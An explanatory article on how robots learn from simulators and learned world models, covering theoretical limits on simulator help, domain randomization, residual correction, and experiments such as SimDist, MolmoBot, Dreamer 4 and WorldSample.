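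If the agent has no idea where the simulator is wrong, the simulator may not reduce the number of real observations needed. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) considered tasks with S states, A actions and H steps. They proved that learning a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of H³SA/ε² real observations even with unlimited data from a similar system, which is the same order as with no simulator. For a task of 20 steps and an ε of 0.01, the result applies even when the simulator's probabilities are off by only 0.0012. In the hard cases, the real system differs from the simulator just enough to change which action is best. The agent has to check for such small differences everywhere, and detecting them takes many observations, just as it does to tell a 90% probability from an 89% one.

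The outlook is better if the differences are few and large. Qu and colleagues assume that each combination of state and action either behaves exactly as in the simulator or differs by at least a known amount β. The agent first looks for the set B of combinations that differ, then collects detailed data only on those. The number of real observations becomes roughly

$$\frac{H^3\,|B|}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^2 S^2 A}{(\sigma\beta)^2}$$

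where |B| is the number of combinations that differ and σ measures how easily the agent can reach the hardest one. Take 16 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and an accuracy of 0.05, and ignore constants and logarithms. Learning from scratch takes 205 million observations. If 4 of the 64 combinations differ and σβ is 0.2, finding them takes 10 million and learning them takes another 13 million. The simulator has then saved almost nine-tenths of the real data.

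The test environment was a grid of 16 squares. The real version had three squares that trapped the agent, and the simulated version had none. The method found the best policy after about a million real steps, learning faster than a standard method that used no simulated data. It still did better than the standard method with β set to 0.45, although the true value was between 0.05 and 0.4.

Wu and colleagues object that real discrepancies come in all sizes, so no fixed β separates right from wrong. Their method instead needs an upper limit ν on the simulator's error for each state and action. They argue that some such knowledge is unavoidable, because earlier work on one-step problems showed that without it no method can guarantee better results than ignoring the simulator. After K real runs of the task and N simulated ones, their policy falls short of the best by at most about

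$$H \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{SA}{K}},\; H\nu + \sqrt{\frac{S}{N/C^* + K/A}}\right\}$$

Only the second option uses the simulator. More simulated runs shrink the square root but don't change the term Hν. Unlimited simulated data can therefore replace about SA/(Hν)² real runs. The table gives results for a task with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a highest possible reward of 10, again without constants and logarithms.

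| Simulator's error ν | Shortfall in total reward | Real runs with the same guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 400,000 |

A simulator that is ten times more accurate can replace a hundred times as many real runs. But even with the best of these simulators, achieving a shortfall of 0.05 instead of 0.1 would take 1.6 million real runs, as many as without a simulator. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular task may be much easier.

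A simulator can also save real trials by ruling out bad actions. Feng, Yin and Yang (2019) proved in *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* that this reduces the real data needed, sometimes to much less than learning from scratch requires. Suppose a simulator's success rates for ten grips are each off by at most 10 points, and the highest is 90%. Any grip the simulator puts below 70% cannot be the best, so the engineer doesn't need to test it. If the simulator puts all ten between 80% and 90%, she has to test them all.

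Cautious methods allow for the simulator's errors by planning for the worst real system consistent with it, which can make a robot too conservative. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (2026) narrows the range of possible systems by combining a few real observations with what the engineer already knows about how the simulator and the real system are related. The resulting policies are less conservative and closer to the best policy for the real system.

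### Using a simulator to learn how to explore

A policy that fails in reality may also collect poor data for correcting itself. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a kind of combination lock. At each step, the agent chooses between two actions. Simulation and reality differ in only one place, which the agent reaches by choosing the first action many times in a row. The best policy in the simulator always chooses the second action, so it never gets there. If the agent instead acts at random, its chance of getting there halves with each additional choice required, so a lock with 19 choices takes about half a million attempts.

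Wagenmaker and colleagues' solution is to train policies in the simulator to explore. Simulation and reality are the same until the end of the lock, so a policy that reaches the end in one also reaches it in the other. They argue that exploring usually takes less precision than succeeding. For example, a robot can learn something about a nail from a clumsy blow, even though it has to hit the nail squarely to drive it in.

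The algorithm first trains a set of policies that together visit every kind of situation in the simulator. In the real environment, it follows one of them for part of a run and then acts at random, because a policy that covers the simulator well can miss important situations in reality. The algorithm learns a new policy from the data these runs produce, compares it with the simulator's best policy in real trials, and keeps the better one.

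The theorem behind this method has several conditions. Simulation and reality must have the same states, actions, rewards and starting point, and their transition probabilities may differ by at most ε<sub>sim</sub>. In each of them, *d* features of the state and action must determine the next-state probabilities by a linear formula. Some policy in the simulator must exercise every combination of its features with a strength of at least λ. The functions that the program uses to estimate future reward must also be flexible enough to represent one step of planning exactly. If, in addition,

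$$\varepsilon_{\text{sim}} \leq \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H A^3}$$

then a number of real runs proportional to

$$\frac{d^2 H^{16}}{\varepsilon^8}\,\ln\frac{H|F|}{\delta}$$

is enough to learn a policy within ε of the best, where |F| is the number of functions the program can choose from. The limit on the simulator's error does not depend on ε, so the agent can in principle become far more accurate than its simulator. By contrast, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that on some tasks, an agent that starts from the simulator's best policy and adds random actions needs a number of runs that grows as 2<sup>H</sup>.

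These numbers are of little practical use. With 5 features, 10 steps, 4 actions and a λ of 0.1, the simulator's probabilities would have to be right to about one part in two million. H<sup>16</sup> is also larger than 2<sup>H</sup> until tasks are about 110 steps long. The theorem does show that a simulator can help even when its best policy fails in reality, but experiments are needed to find out whether it helps on ordinary tasks.

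Wagenmaker and colleagues first tried the method between pairs of simulators, with the second standing in for reality. In one task, a robot had to touch a hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick. The policy trained to touch the ball never touched it in the second simulator, so it had no successes to learn from. The exploration policies also missed most of the time, but they made contact often enough for the robot to learn the task. In a second task, hammering a nail, the robot did learn from the transferred policy, but more slowly and with a much lower final success rate than when it used exploration policies.

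They then had a real robot arm push a puck from the center of a surface to its edge. They trained 15 exploration policies for 20 million steps in a simulator, which would have taken the real arm 29 days at its rate of eight actions a second. They also trained a policy to do the task itself. It failed on the real arm, although they had varied the friction during training. After further training on real data that it collected itself, it still failed in all six runs. When the exploration policies collected the data, the robot learned the task in all six. If the two methods were equally good, a split this clean would happen by chance only about once in 460 times. The evidence is therefore strong despite the small number of runs, but it covers only one task, with one simulator and one arm.

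## How are physics simulators corrected for robots?

In the puck experiment, Wagenmaker and colleagues left the faulty simulator as it was and used it to collect better data. Engineers more often correct the simulator or train a policy that can cope with its errors. Both methods are meant to shrink the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2026) that this doesn't require a perfect copy of the world, because a policy can succeed in both places if it is robust to the differences between them.

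The first step is to find out which differences between the simulation and reality matter. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends sending the same commands to the simulated and real robots and comparing how they respond. If they move alike but the real robot still fails, the simulated physics may be accurate. The real cameras may capture something the simulated ones did not, or the simulation's test of success may be too lenient. For example, a simulation might count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would drop out of a real fixture.

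### Fitting the physical parameters

The box robot was doing system identification when it used its shoves to estimate friction. In this method, an engineer gives the simulator the same commands the real robot received and compares the simulated movements with the recorded ones. The engineer then adjusts physical parameters such as masses, friction and motor strength until the two match.

Many recordings of a robot's motion fit more than one set of simulator values. For example, a motor that pushes a 2 kg load with 20 newtons and one that pushes a 3 kg load with 30 newtons both accelerate their loads at 10 m/s², so a recording of that motion fits either. If the engineer adds a 1 kg weight, the first load accelerates at 6.7 m/s² and the second at 7.5 m/s², so a new recording can distinguish them. *Physical AI* recommends loaded lifts for this reason, along with fast reversals to test the motors'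 response and controlled pushes to measure friction. A grasp that never slips provides little information about sliding friction.

System identification cannot fix a simulator whose equations are wrong or incomplete, such as one that leaves out twisting cables or the soft pads on a gripper. The correct parameter values can also change after the engineer measures them. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery, whose voltage drops under load and varies with temperature and age. When the voltage drops, so does the motors' maximum torque, which simulators rarely model. A robot measured on a full battery may therefore be noticeably weaker once the battery has drained.

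### Training over many possible physics

Domain randomization changes the policy and leaves the simulator's equations alone. Each practice run uses different physical parameters ξ, drawn from a distribution *p* that the engineer chooses, and training looks for the policy that does best on average:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big]$$

J is again the expected total reward, here for the policy with parameters θ in a world with physics ξ. The method can work without real data, although measurements help the engineer choose *p*.

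Suppose the box robot gets one shove, cannot measure the floor, and is penalized by the square of the box's distance from the 50 cm line. If it trains on friction values spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, the best speed is 2.02 m/s. The box then stops at 69 cm on the most slippery floor and 35 cm on the roughest. If the engineer widens the range to between 0.1 and 1.0 to be safe, the best speed drops to 1.58 m/s, because the penalty for overshooting on a very slippery floor is so large. On a floor with friction 0.6, the box then stops at 21 cm. The wider range makes the policy less accurate on every floor in the original range except the most slippery.

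The best-known demonstration of domain randomization is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI used an automatic version of the method, which widened each parameter's range whenever the policy did well enough within the current one. Training lasted months and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. According to *Physical AI*, the real hand solved cubes needing 15 face rotations in six of ten trials, and the hardest cubes, which need 26, in two of ten. Six out of ten corresponds to a success rate of about 97% per rotation, so the individual movements were quite reliable, and much of the failure rate came from the number of rotations required. The hand also had help from sensors inside the cube and a conventional program that worked out which faces to turn.

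Real data can also improve the distribution. A method called SimOpt runs the current policy on the robot, adjusts *p* until simulated runs resemble the real ones, retrains the policy and repeats. *Physical AI* reports that policies trained this way opened real drawers and put a swinging peg into a hole. It also warns that a simulator fitted to one policy's behavior can remain wrong about situations which that policy never reaches but a later one may.

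### Learning the simulator's error

Engineers can also keep the simulator and train a neural network to correct its errors. This network, called a residual model, resembles the discrepancy term that Kennedy and O'Hagan added to their equations. In an early success with walking robots, the network learned to predict how much torque the real motors delivered after a series of commands, which is hard to derive from first principles.

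ASAP (2025) does this for a whole humanoid robot. Its developers first trained a policy in simulation to imitate recorded human-like motions, then ran it on the real robot and recorded what happened. From these recordings they trained a network δ that alters each action inside the simulator:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The network learns whatever alteration makes the simulated robot move as the real one did. If a real knee motor delivers only 80% of each commanded movement but the simulator models it as delivering 100%, δ learns to subtract a fifth of each command. A policy trained in the corrected simulator then learns to command 12.5 degrees when it needs 10, which is also the right command for the real knee. In the tests that *Physical AI* describes, which included a real Unitree G1 humanoid, ASAP followed agile motions more accurately than system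 identification, domain randomization, or a network that corrected the predicted motion directly.

A residual model can fit its data for the wrong reason. If a joint sensor is misaligned, δ may learn to cancel the misalignment in the recorded motions but increase the error at other speeds or with a heavier load. *Physical AI* therefore advises testing the model at speeds, loads and points of contact that were not in the recordings. ASAP's form of correction acts only through the robot's commands, so it cannot make a rigid simulated floor sink under the robot's feet.

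### Adapting during operation

An adaptive policy keeps adjusting while the robot is running, whereas with the other methods the engineer finishes the correction before the robot starts work. The policy's real-world data are the last few moments of commands and sensor readings, and it uses them to update only its internal estimate of its situation.

The box robot with the randomized policy could do this if it were allowed a second shove. The first shove, at 2.02 m/s, moves the box 35 cm, which implies a friction coefficient of 0.6. The robot can then work out that the remaining 15 cm needs a speed of 1.34 m/s. In practice, engineers often train a teacher policy that receives the true friction and load from the simulator, then train a student policy to match it using only the recent history. The student learns to recognize a slippery floor from how the robot's legs have been moving.

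The student learns to respond to changes, such as a load added mid-task or a foot that starts to slip, only if its training includes them. The method also needs some evidence before it can respond, so it can't anticipate the first slip. The student can recognize only differences that resemble something in its training, although these can span a wide range. Understanding AI reports that the robotics company Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator, and that the model could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

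### Simulation Distillation

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) presents SimDist, a method that trains a multi-part world model in a simulator, then makes a small correction by retraining only one part on data from the real robot.

An encoder turns camera images or terrain maps, along with joint readings, into a list of 64 numbers. A dynamics model predicts how that list will change under a proposed series of actions. A reward model scores the predicted steps, and a value model scores everything after them. At each step, a planner tries several hundred series of actions in the model and favors those with the highest scores. Each series covers only one second for a robot arm and half a second for a walking robot.

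During the real trials, SimDist freezes everything except the dynamics model. Each real step supplies a training example, because the encoder turns the robot's next observation into a list of numbers that can be compared with the predicted list, so nobody has to judge whether the trial went well. The planner uses the improved predictions in the next round of trials, and the process repeats.

Levy and colleagues argue that the frozen parts transfer because they only have to rank situations correctly. For example, the value model might give a half-inserted peg a score of 0.9 and a peg lying beside the hole 0.4, when the real chances of success are 0.6 and 0.2. Both scores are wrong, but the planner still picks the half-inserted peg. Correct ranking isn't enough for the dynamics model, which has to predict the situation each action leads to. If it predicts that a foot will grip and the foot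 slides, the planner scores a future that won't happen. Levy and colleagues also found that methods that retrain everything at once often lose what they learned in simulation, which they attribute to having to relearn the whole task from a little real data.

The experiments covered four tasks. In two of them, a robot arm had to pick up a square peg and insert it into a hole, or pick up a table leg and screw it into a table. In the other two, a four-legged robot had to cross either two sloping Teflon-covered panels with slippery plastic wrapped around its feet, or two overlapping pads of memory foam, which the simulator did not model. The main alternatives tested on the walking tasks were IQL and RLPD, which improve a policy directly from real trials. All the methods used the same reward model and the same amount of real data, 36 minutes on the slope and 32 on the foam, slightly more than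 the 15 to 30 minutes stated in the paper's summary. The table shows the total successful crossings across three speeds.

| Method | Slippery slope | Memory foam |
|---|---|---|
| SimDist before any real data | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Imitation policy from which IQL and RLPD started | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| IQL after real data | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| RLPD after real data | 0 of 15 | Not tested, because the robot became unstable |
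| SimDist after real data | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Retraining cut the dynamics model's prediction error by three-quarters on a held-out recording of the robot crossing the slope. The retrained model correctly predicted that the front left foot would slip, whereas the original had predicted that it would hold.

For the arm, the comparison also included a method that transfers only the value model from simulation and two that imitate human demonstrations, one of them the large commercial model π0.5. Over 20 trials per condition, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best other method, and its lead grew when the starting positions varied more. This comparison is less even than the one for walking. SimDist had a reward model from the simulator that scored partial progress, while IQL and RLPD received a reward only when the arm completed the task, but they started with 20 human demonstrations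 and the basic version of SimDist had none.

Using so little real data depended on having a great deal of simulated data. For the four-legged robot, Levy and colleagues generated about 100 million steps, equivalent to 24 days of continuous walking, in seven hours on one graphics processor. They deliberately included mistakes and recoveries. A planner considers many bad actions, and the model has to predict that they will turn out badly. In simulated tests of peg insertion, the full method succeeded 90% of the time. It succeeded 6% of the time with a tenth of the data, and 10% with the same amount of data from expert behavior alone.

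The experiments covered one task at a time, with accurate simulators. The method could fail if states that are close to success in the simulator are not close in reality. For example, a peg pressed at an angle against the rim of a hole might be almost inserted in the simulator but jammed in reality, and more accurate predictions would then help the planner reach that jammed position. The encoder could also discard information that matters only in the real world, and retraining the dynamics model would not recover it.

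### Why walking transfers and cloth does not

Before it had any real-world data, SimDist's walking robot failed on Teflon and often failed on foam. Training robots in simulators to walk on ordinary ground is now routine. Understanding AI writes that practically every company making humanoid robots uses this approach, and one of them, Figure, says it gets years of simulated practice in a few hours.

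Part of the reason is that the equations for rigid bodies with joints describe a walking robot well, and its manufacturer knows the size and weight of every part. Errors in friction also hardly matter as long as the feet don't slip, because the robot moves the same way whether the coefficient is 0.5 or 0.9. This changes abruptly when the feet start to slide. On the steeper Teflon panel, at 5.7 degrees, a robot would slide even while standing still if the coefficient were below 0.10. Levy and colleagues had trained their simulated expert on values from 0.2 to 1.2.

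The robot can also correct itself often, 50 times a second in SimDist, and can usually recover from one slightly misplaced step. Walking practice is easy to score because even a clumsy step forward earns some reward. By contrast, a robot that flails at random near a hammer and a nail may make millions of attempts without driving the nail in. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated hand did not learn to hammer when it was rewarded only for success. With rewards for intermediate steps, it learned in 50 hours, but with an awkward grip that probably wouldn't have worked in reality. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours. More accurate physics would not have removed the need for intermediate rewards or demonstrations.

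Handling objects also makes contact much harder to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction depends on how fast the surfaces slide, and a contact can switch suddenly between sticking, slipping and letting go. As Aljalbout and colleagues explain, simulators use simpler rules so that they run fast enough. MuJoCo, the simulator in the MBPO tests, lets solid objects overlap slightly. Suppose a hole leaves 0.1 mm of clearance around a peg and the simulator allows an overlap of 0.2 mm. A peg 0.3 mm off center then slides in, while a real one would jam. The same overlap would make no difference to a foot landing on a floor.

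Because training can exploit such flaws, *Physical AI* suggests rerunning successful simulated attempts with smaller time steps or slightly different contact settings and discarding those that no longer succeed. This check needs no real trials and catches successes that depend on the simulator's arithmetic, but it does not show whether the simulated friction is correct.

Cloth is also harder to describe than a rigid object. A mug's position and orientation take six numbers, but a crumpled shirt can fold in a practically unlimited number of ways. Some methods guarantee that simulated cloth never passes through itself, but someone still has to measure the particular shirt's stiffness, damping and friction. Turbulent fluids are chaotic, like the weather. A robot filling a glass may not need to predict the water's exact motion, but it does need to know when the water will spill. Some researchers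 hope to avoid physics equations altogether by learning simulators from video.

### Can enough variety replace real robot data?

The Allen Institute for AI tested how well a robot could learn to handle rigid objects from simulation alone. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes 1.7 million demonstrations that the institute's researchers generated in simulated houses, which Understanding AI puts at 5,704 hours and 94,200 environments. Programs given the exact position of every object planned the movements, and the researchers varied the lighting, textures, friction and cameras. They then trained a policy, MolmoBot, to imitate the demonstrations from camera images. They used no data from real robots, although the vision-language model inside the policy had already been trained on real images and text.

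The researchers ran 120 trials per policy on a real Franka arm in four settings, with objects and rooms that were new to MolmoBot. MolmoBot succeeded in picking up an object and putting it somewhere else in 79.2% of its trials. The comparison policy, a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%.

The researchers attribute this lead to their data, but the data explains only part of it. They also trained a policy with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the simulated data. It reached 46.5%, only 7 points above π0.5, a difference that could easily be chance in 120 trials. The other 33 points separate two policies trained on the same simulated data, so they must come mainly from model design and training. The best evidence that the data helped is that the policy with π0's design did much better than π0 itself, which was trained on real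 data.

Opening doors was harder. A second robot succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. In nine real trials with three doors that had to be pulled, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults interfered with these trials, so it is unclear how much of the drop the simulator caused.

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Understanding AI that the team had bet that large amounts of diversity would overcome the sim-to-real gap. The project's tests give this mixed support. Raising the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 clearly helped the real arm pick up objects. More kinds of object helped in simulation, but the benefit on the real arm soon leveled off. More simulated environments made little difference in simulation or on the real arm. The tests were small, with 30 real trials per policy in one room, and each simulated environment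 already contained several rooms. Still, they suggest that the variety of houses was not the most important factor for picking things up.

*MolmoB0T* limits its claims to rigid objects and objects with hinges or joints. It says that soft objects and tasks that depend on delicate contact need better simulators, and that reliable use may still require data from where the robot will work, including data on its own failures there. The aim is to need far less real data and to collect it only for what is hard to simulate.

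Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, is more optimistic. He argues that a model trained to adapt to enough different simulated worlds and robot bodies will treat the real world as one more variation. The robot with the sawed-off legs is evidence for this, since few engineers would have planned for that case. But Pathak has a company to promote, and his argument is weaker for effects that none of the simulated worlds include. SimDist's walking model had trained on varied terrain and used its recent history to adapt, yet it crossed the foam in only 5 of 15 trials before it received real data.

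Optimists can also point out that simulations are getting easier to build. In one experiment that *Physical AI* reviews, an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned a video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene, then wrote and tested a control program there. Ten of 18 tasks worked in the simulation, and eight of those ten also worked on real arms. But on a larger benchmark, where agents had to reconstruct both the scene and the behavior in a video, the best of nine agents had a success rate of 25.5%, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. A video may not show physical properties such as how hard a drawer is to pull.

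Most of the experts whom Understanding AI interviewed did not share Krishna's and Pathak's optimism. The case for doubt is strongest for tasks that depend heavily on friction or deformation, because simulating these accurately requires measurements of the real objects. *Physical AI* notes that even when a policy's makers describe it as trained entirely in simulation, engineers may have used real data to set the physical parameters, rebuild a scene or choose the best version of the policy.

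Many teams train on both real and simulated data. *Physical AI* cites a study of a robot arm and a humanoid in which adding simulated data improved real performance by 38% on average. In another study, a robot used camera images to push objects across a table. When real data were scarce, simulated data multiplied its success rate by between two and seven. Adding more simulated data eventually stopped helping unless the amount of real data also increased, and making the physics more accurate helped more than making the images more realistic.

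## Can a world model learned from recordings replace real practice?

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows an action. It can model objects that are hard to describe with equations but easy to film, such as a crumpled shirt, without anyone measuring the shirt's stiffness or friction. However, its accuracy depends on which situations the recordings cover, and recordings of robots at work are scarce.

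### How a learned simulator works

Most learned simulators, like SimDist's world model, have two main parts. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a code, and a dynamics model predicts the next code from the current one and an action. A robot can search these predictions for good actions at every step, as SimDist does, or practice in the simulator beforehand and use the policy it learns.

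In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) used the second approach on four real robots, without a physics simulator or earlier recordings. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes their work as an early real-world case of this kind of learning. While a robot moved, a separate process kept training the world model on everything the robot had recorded. The same process trained the policy on imagined rollouts of 16 steps, in batches of about 16,000. Predicting short codes instead of whole images made this training fast and reduced the buildup of errors.

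As in NEUBAY, the score of an imagined rollout combines predicted rewards with a learned estimate *v* of all later reward:

$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}\big)$$

If λ is 0, the score uses one predicted reward and relies on *v* for everything after it. If λ is 1, it uses every predicted reward in the rollout and needs *v* only at the end. Values in between reduce the harm from errors in either the predicted rewards or *v*. The policy's training could not alter the world model, because the policy might then have raised its scores by making the model's predictions more optimistic.

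### Walking after an hour of practice

The four-legged robot in the DayDreamer experiments started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and was walking after about an hour, or about 72,000 actions at 20 per second. SAC, the model-free method from the MBPO tests, learned only to roll over in the same time. The researchers then kept knocking the walking robot down with a pole. After ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. These results come from a single training run, and a person had to move the robot whenever it reached the edge of its practice area.

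Two robot arms took longer to learn, partly because they earned a reward only when they grasped or delivered an object. One took eight hours to learn to move balls between bins. The other took ten hours to learn to move a soft object tied to its gripper by a string, and it then worked about as fast as a human operator. It sometimes used the string to pull the object out of a corner, which would be hard to learn in a physics simulator that handled string badly.

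The second arm had trained after dark, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose. The model could not have anticipated sunlight from recordings made at night. The arm took about five hours to recover, which was still faster than learning the task again from scratch. On the fourth robot, a small wheeled one, a method without a world model did about as well as the one with a world model.

DayDreamer made real practice more productive but did not replace it. Wu and colleagues point out that many hours of practice also wear out the hardware. More recent systems are designed to learn mostly from existing recordings.

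### Video that does not show the actions

Most video shows what happened but not the commands that caused it. A model can learn from kitchen videos that a hand near a cup will probably pick it up. Planning a robot's movements also requires predicting what would happen if its gripper moved five centimeters to the left.

Three recent projects used different kinds of recordings. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) combined internet video with a small set of robot recordings. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used video filmed from the point of view of people doing everyday tasks.

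| System | Recordings | Part with recorded actions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours from robot arms | Real arms in two new laboratories |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of Minecraft | All, but 100 hours gave most of the benefit | 1,000 episodes in the actual game |
| DreamDojo | 44,711 hours of human video, then a smaller robot data set | 884 hours of human video with measured hand movements, plus the robot data | Predictions compared with recordings of a real humanoid |

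V-JEPA 2 first learns to fill in hidden parts of videos. It predicts their codes, not their pixels, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a dynamics model on the robot recordings, which included both successes and failures. To plan, the robot receives a picture of the goal and looks for the actions that minimize

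$$E(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

where *z* is the code of the current image, *s* is the position of the gripper, P is the code predicted after *T* actions, and *z*<sub>goal</sub> is the code of the goal picture. The robot uses model predictive control, so it plans again after every action.

Assran and colleagues collected no data in the two laboratories where they tested their robot arms. The gripper still got within 4 cm of its target in three reaching tests, and the arms could also pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that recordings can replace local practice for simple tasks. However, the arms were of the same type as those in the recordings. In the pick-and-place tests, people supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, including one of the object already in the gripper, so the robot had to plan only a short way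 ahead.

### Diamonds in Minecraft without practice

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues did not let Dreamer 4 practice in the game because they wanted to imitate robotics, where practicing with a half-trained policy can be dangerous. They used recordings of human players to train a world model and a policy that copied the players, then improved the policy by having it practice inside the model. They penalized the policy for straying far from the players' behavior, which left it less room to exploit the model's errors.

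Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long episodes in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model that had learned only to copy the players. Practice inside the model helped most with the hardest steps. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human recordings, but used up to 100 million steps of practice in the game, or 58 days at 20 steps a second. Dreamer 4 did not practice in the real game, but it still needed a lot of real experience, in the form of 106 days of human recordings.

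Few of those recordings needed to include actions, though. When Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it, the model got 85% of the improvement in picture accuracy that all the actions provided. Ten hours gave 53%. In another test, they supplied actions only for video of the game's ordinary landscapes. The model's response to actions carried over fairly well to two very different regions that it had seen only in video without actions.

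People tried 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulation of the game and completed 14. In the best earlier model, they completed five, partly because that model added large structures the player had not built. But Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change. Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could steer the robot through plausible generated scenes.

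### Inferring actions from human video

DreamDojo has to infer the missing actions. One network compares two consecutive frames and compresses the difference into 32 numbers. A second network has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and those numbers, so the numbers must describe what moved. If a hand pushes a box, they might encode a push to the right, which looks similar when a robot does it. The world model uses these inferred actions in its main training. The researchers then replace the layer that receives them and retrain the whole model on recordings that include the target robot's actual commands.

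The standard measure of such a model's picture accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10} e$$

Here *e* is the root-mean-square pixel error as a fraction of the full brightness range. An error of 10% gives 20 decibels, and an error of 1% gives 40.

On four sets of recordings with unfamiliar objects or actions, training on human video reduced pixel error by about 5% (a PSNR gain of about 0.4 decibels). Roughly three-quarters of that gain came from only 55 hours of video filmed in the researchers' laboratory, and the rest came from the other 44,656 hours. Every mixture of data got the same number of training steps, so longer training might have favored the larger mixtures. Pixel error can also miss important differences between videos. Volunteers who compared videos from the larger final version of DreamDojo with those from Cosmos-Predict2.5,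 the general video model it was built on, preferred DreamDojo's physics 73.5% of the time.

### WorldSample: learning from the robot's own attempts

In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) also started from Cosmos-Predict2.5 but retrained it while a real robot arm practiced. They then measured how well different versions of the model predicted held-out recordings of the arm's attempts.

| Robot data used for retraining | PSNR (decibels) | Pixel error |
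|---|---|---|
| None | 8.50 | 38% |
| Human demonstrations | 10.27 | 31% |
| The robot's own attempts | 28.43 | 4% |
| Both | 29.66 | 3% |

Without retraining, the model was nearly useless for this arm, and retraining it on demonstrations helped little. Retraining on the robot's own attempts helped a lot, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the variety of those attempts, since they included failures and recoveries. That is plausible, but the attempts also had other advantages in the comparison. The model had only 20 demonstrations per task, while the robot practiced for thousands of steps, and the test recordings came from the same kind of practice. Testing on such recordings was still right for this purpose, because a robot in training has to predict the results of its own clumsy actions.

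WorldSample uses the retrained model to generate extra training data from each real attempt. It takes a recorded series of actions, changes each one slightly, and has the model generate a video of the result. A separate network classifies the altered attempt as a success or failure. The policy then learns from a mixture of real and generated attempts, with the generated share capped at 30%. The share is smaller while the policy's choice of actions is still uncertain, because errors in the generated data do more harm then. WorldSample also balances generated successes against generated failures to keep the policy's value estimates from becoming too high.

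Xue and colleagues compared WorldSample with two other methods. One used the same real practice but no generated data, and the other, WMPO, trains the policy entirely inside the model. All three methods started from 20 human demonstrations. In the two that used real practice, a person also stepped in to correct the robot when necessary.

| Task | Real practice only | Practice only in the model | WorldSample |
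|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster button | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Inserting a block | 63% | 82% | 95% |
| Picking out the right object | 66% | 72% | 95% |
| Putting an object in a container | 55% | 78% | 84% |
| Moving a ring to another post | 10% | 23% | 42% |
| Average | 56% | 69% | 82% |

Practice in the model did better than real practice on every task, but this does not clearly show that it can replace real practice. WMPO used the same retrained model as WorldSample, and that model had already learned from the robot's real attempts. Combining the two kinds of practice worked best, especially on the harder tasks. It also reduced the average number of real training steps from 56,000 to 23,000 and the training time from 83 minutes to 64.

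The gains depended on how the program used the generated data. On the insertion task, removing the rule that limits generated data while the policy is unsure cut the success rate from 95% to 61%, about the same as with no generated data. Removing the balance between successes and failures cut it to 76%. But removing both safeguards gave 86%, although training took three times as many steps, so the effect of each safeguard is uncertain. All the tests covered one task at a time in a nearly fixed scene, so a new kitchen might require a new round of attempts.

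### Why a model needs to see failures

People who collect demonstrations for robots usually keep the successful ones. That makes sense if the robot only has to copy them, but it biases a world model. If success depends on the next state *s′* and what happens after it, a model trained only on successes learns

$$P(s' \mid s,a,\text{success}) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\; P(\text{success} \mid s')}{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}$$

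instead of the true probability, P(*s′*|*s*,*a*). Suppose a gripper loses its hold in 40% of attempts and recovers in 30% of those, and that every attempt without a slip succeeds. A slip then appears in only 17% of the successful recordings. If the gripper never recovers, no slips appear at all, and the model learns that they cannot happen. More recordings of successes would only make it more certain.

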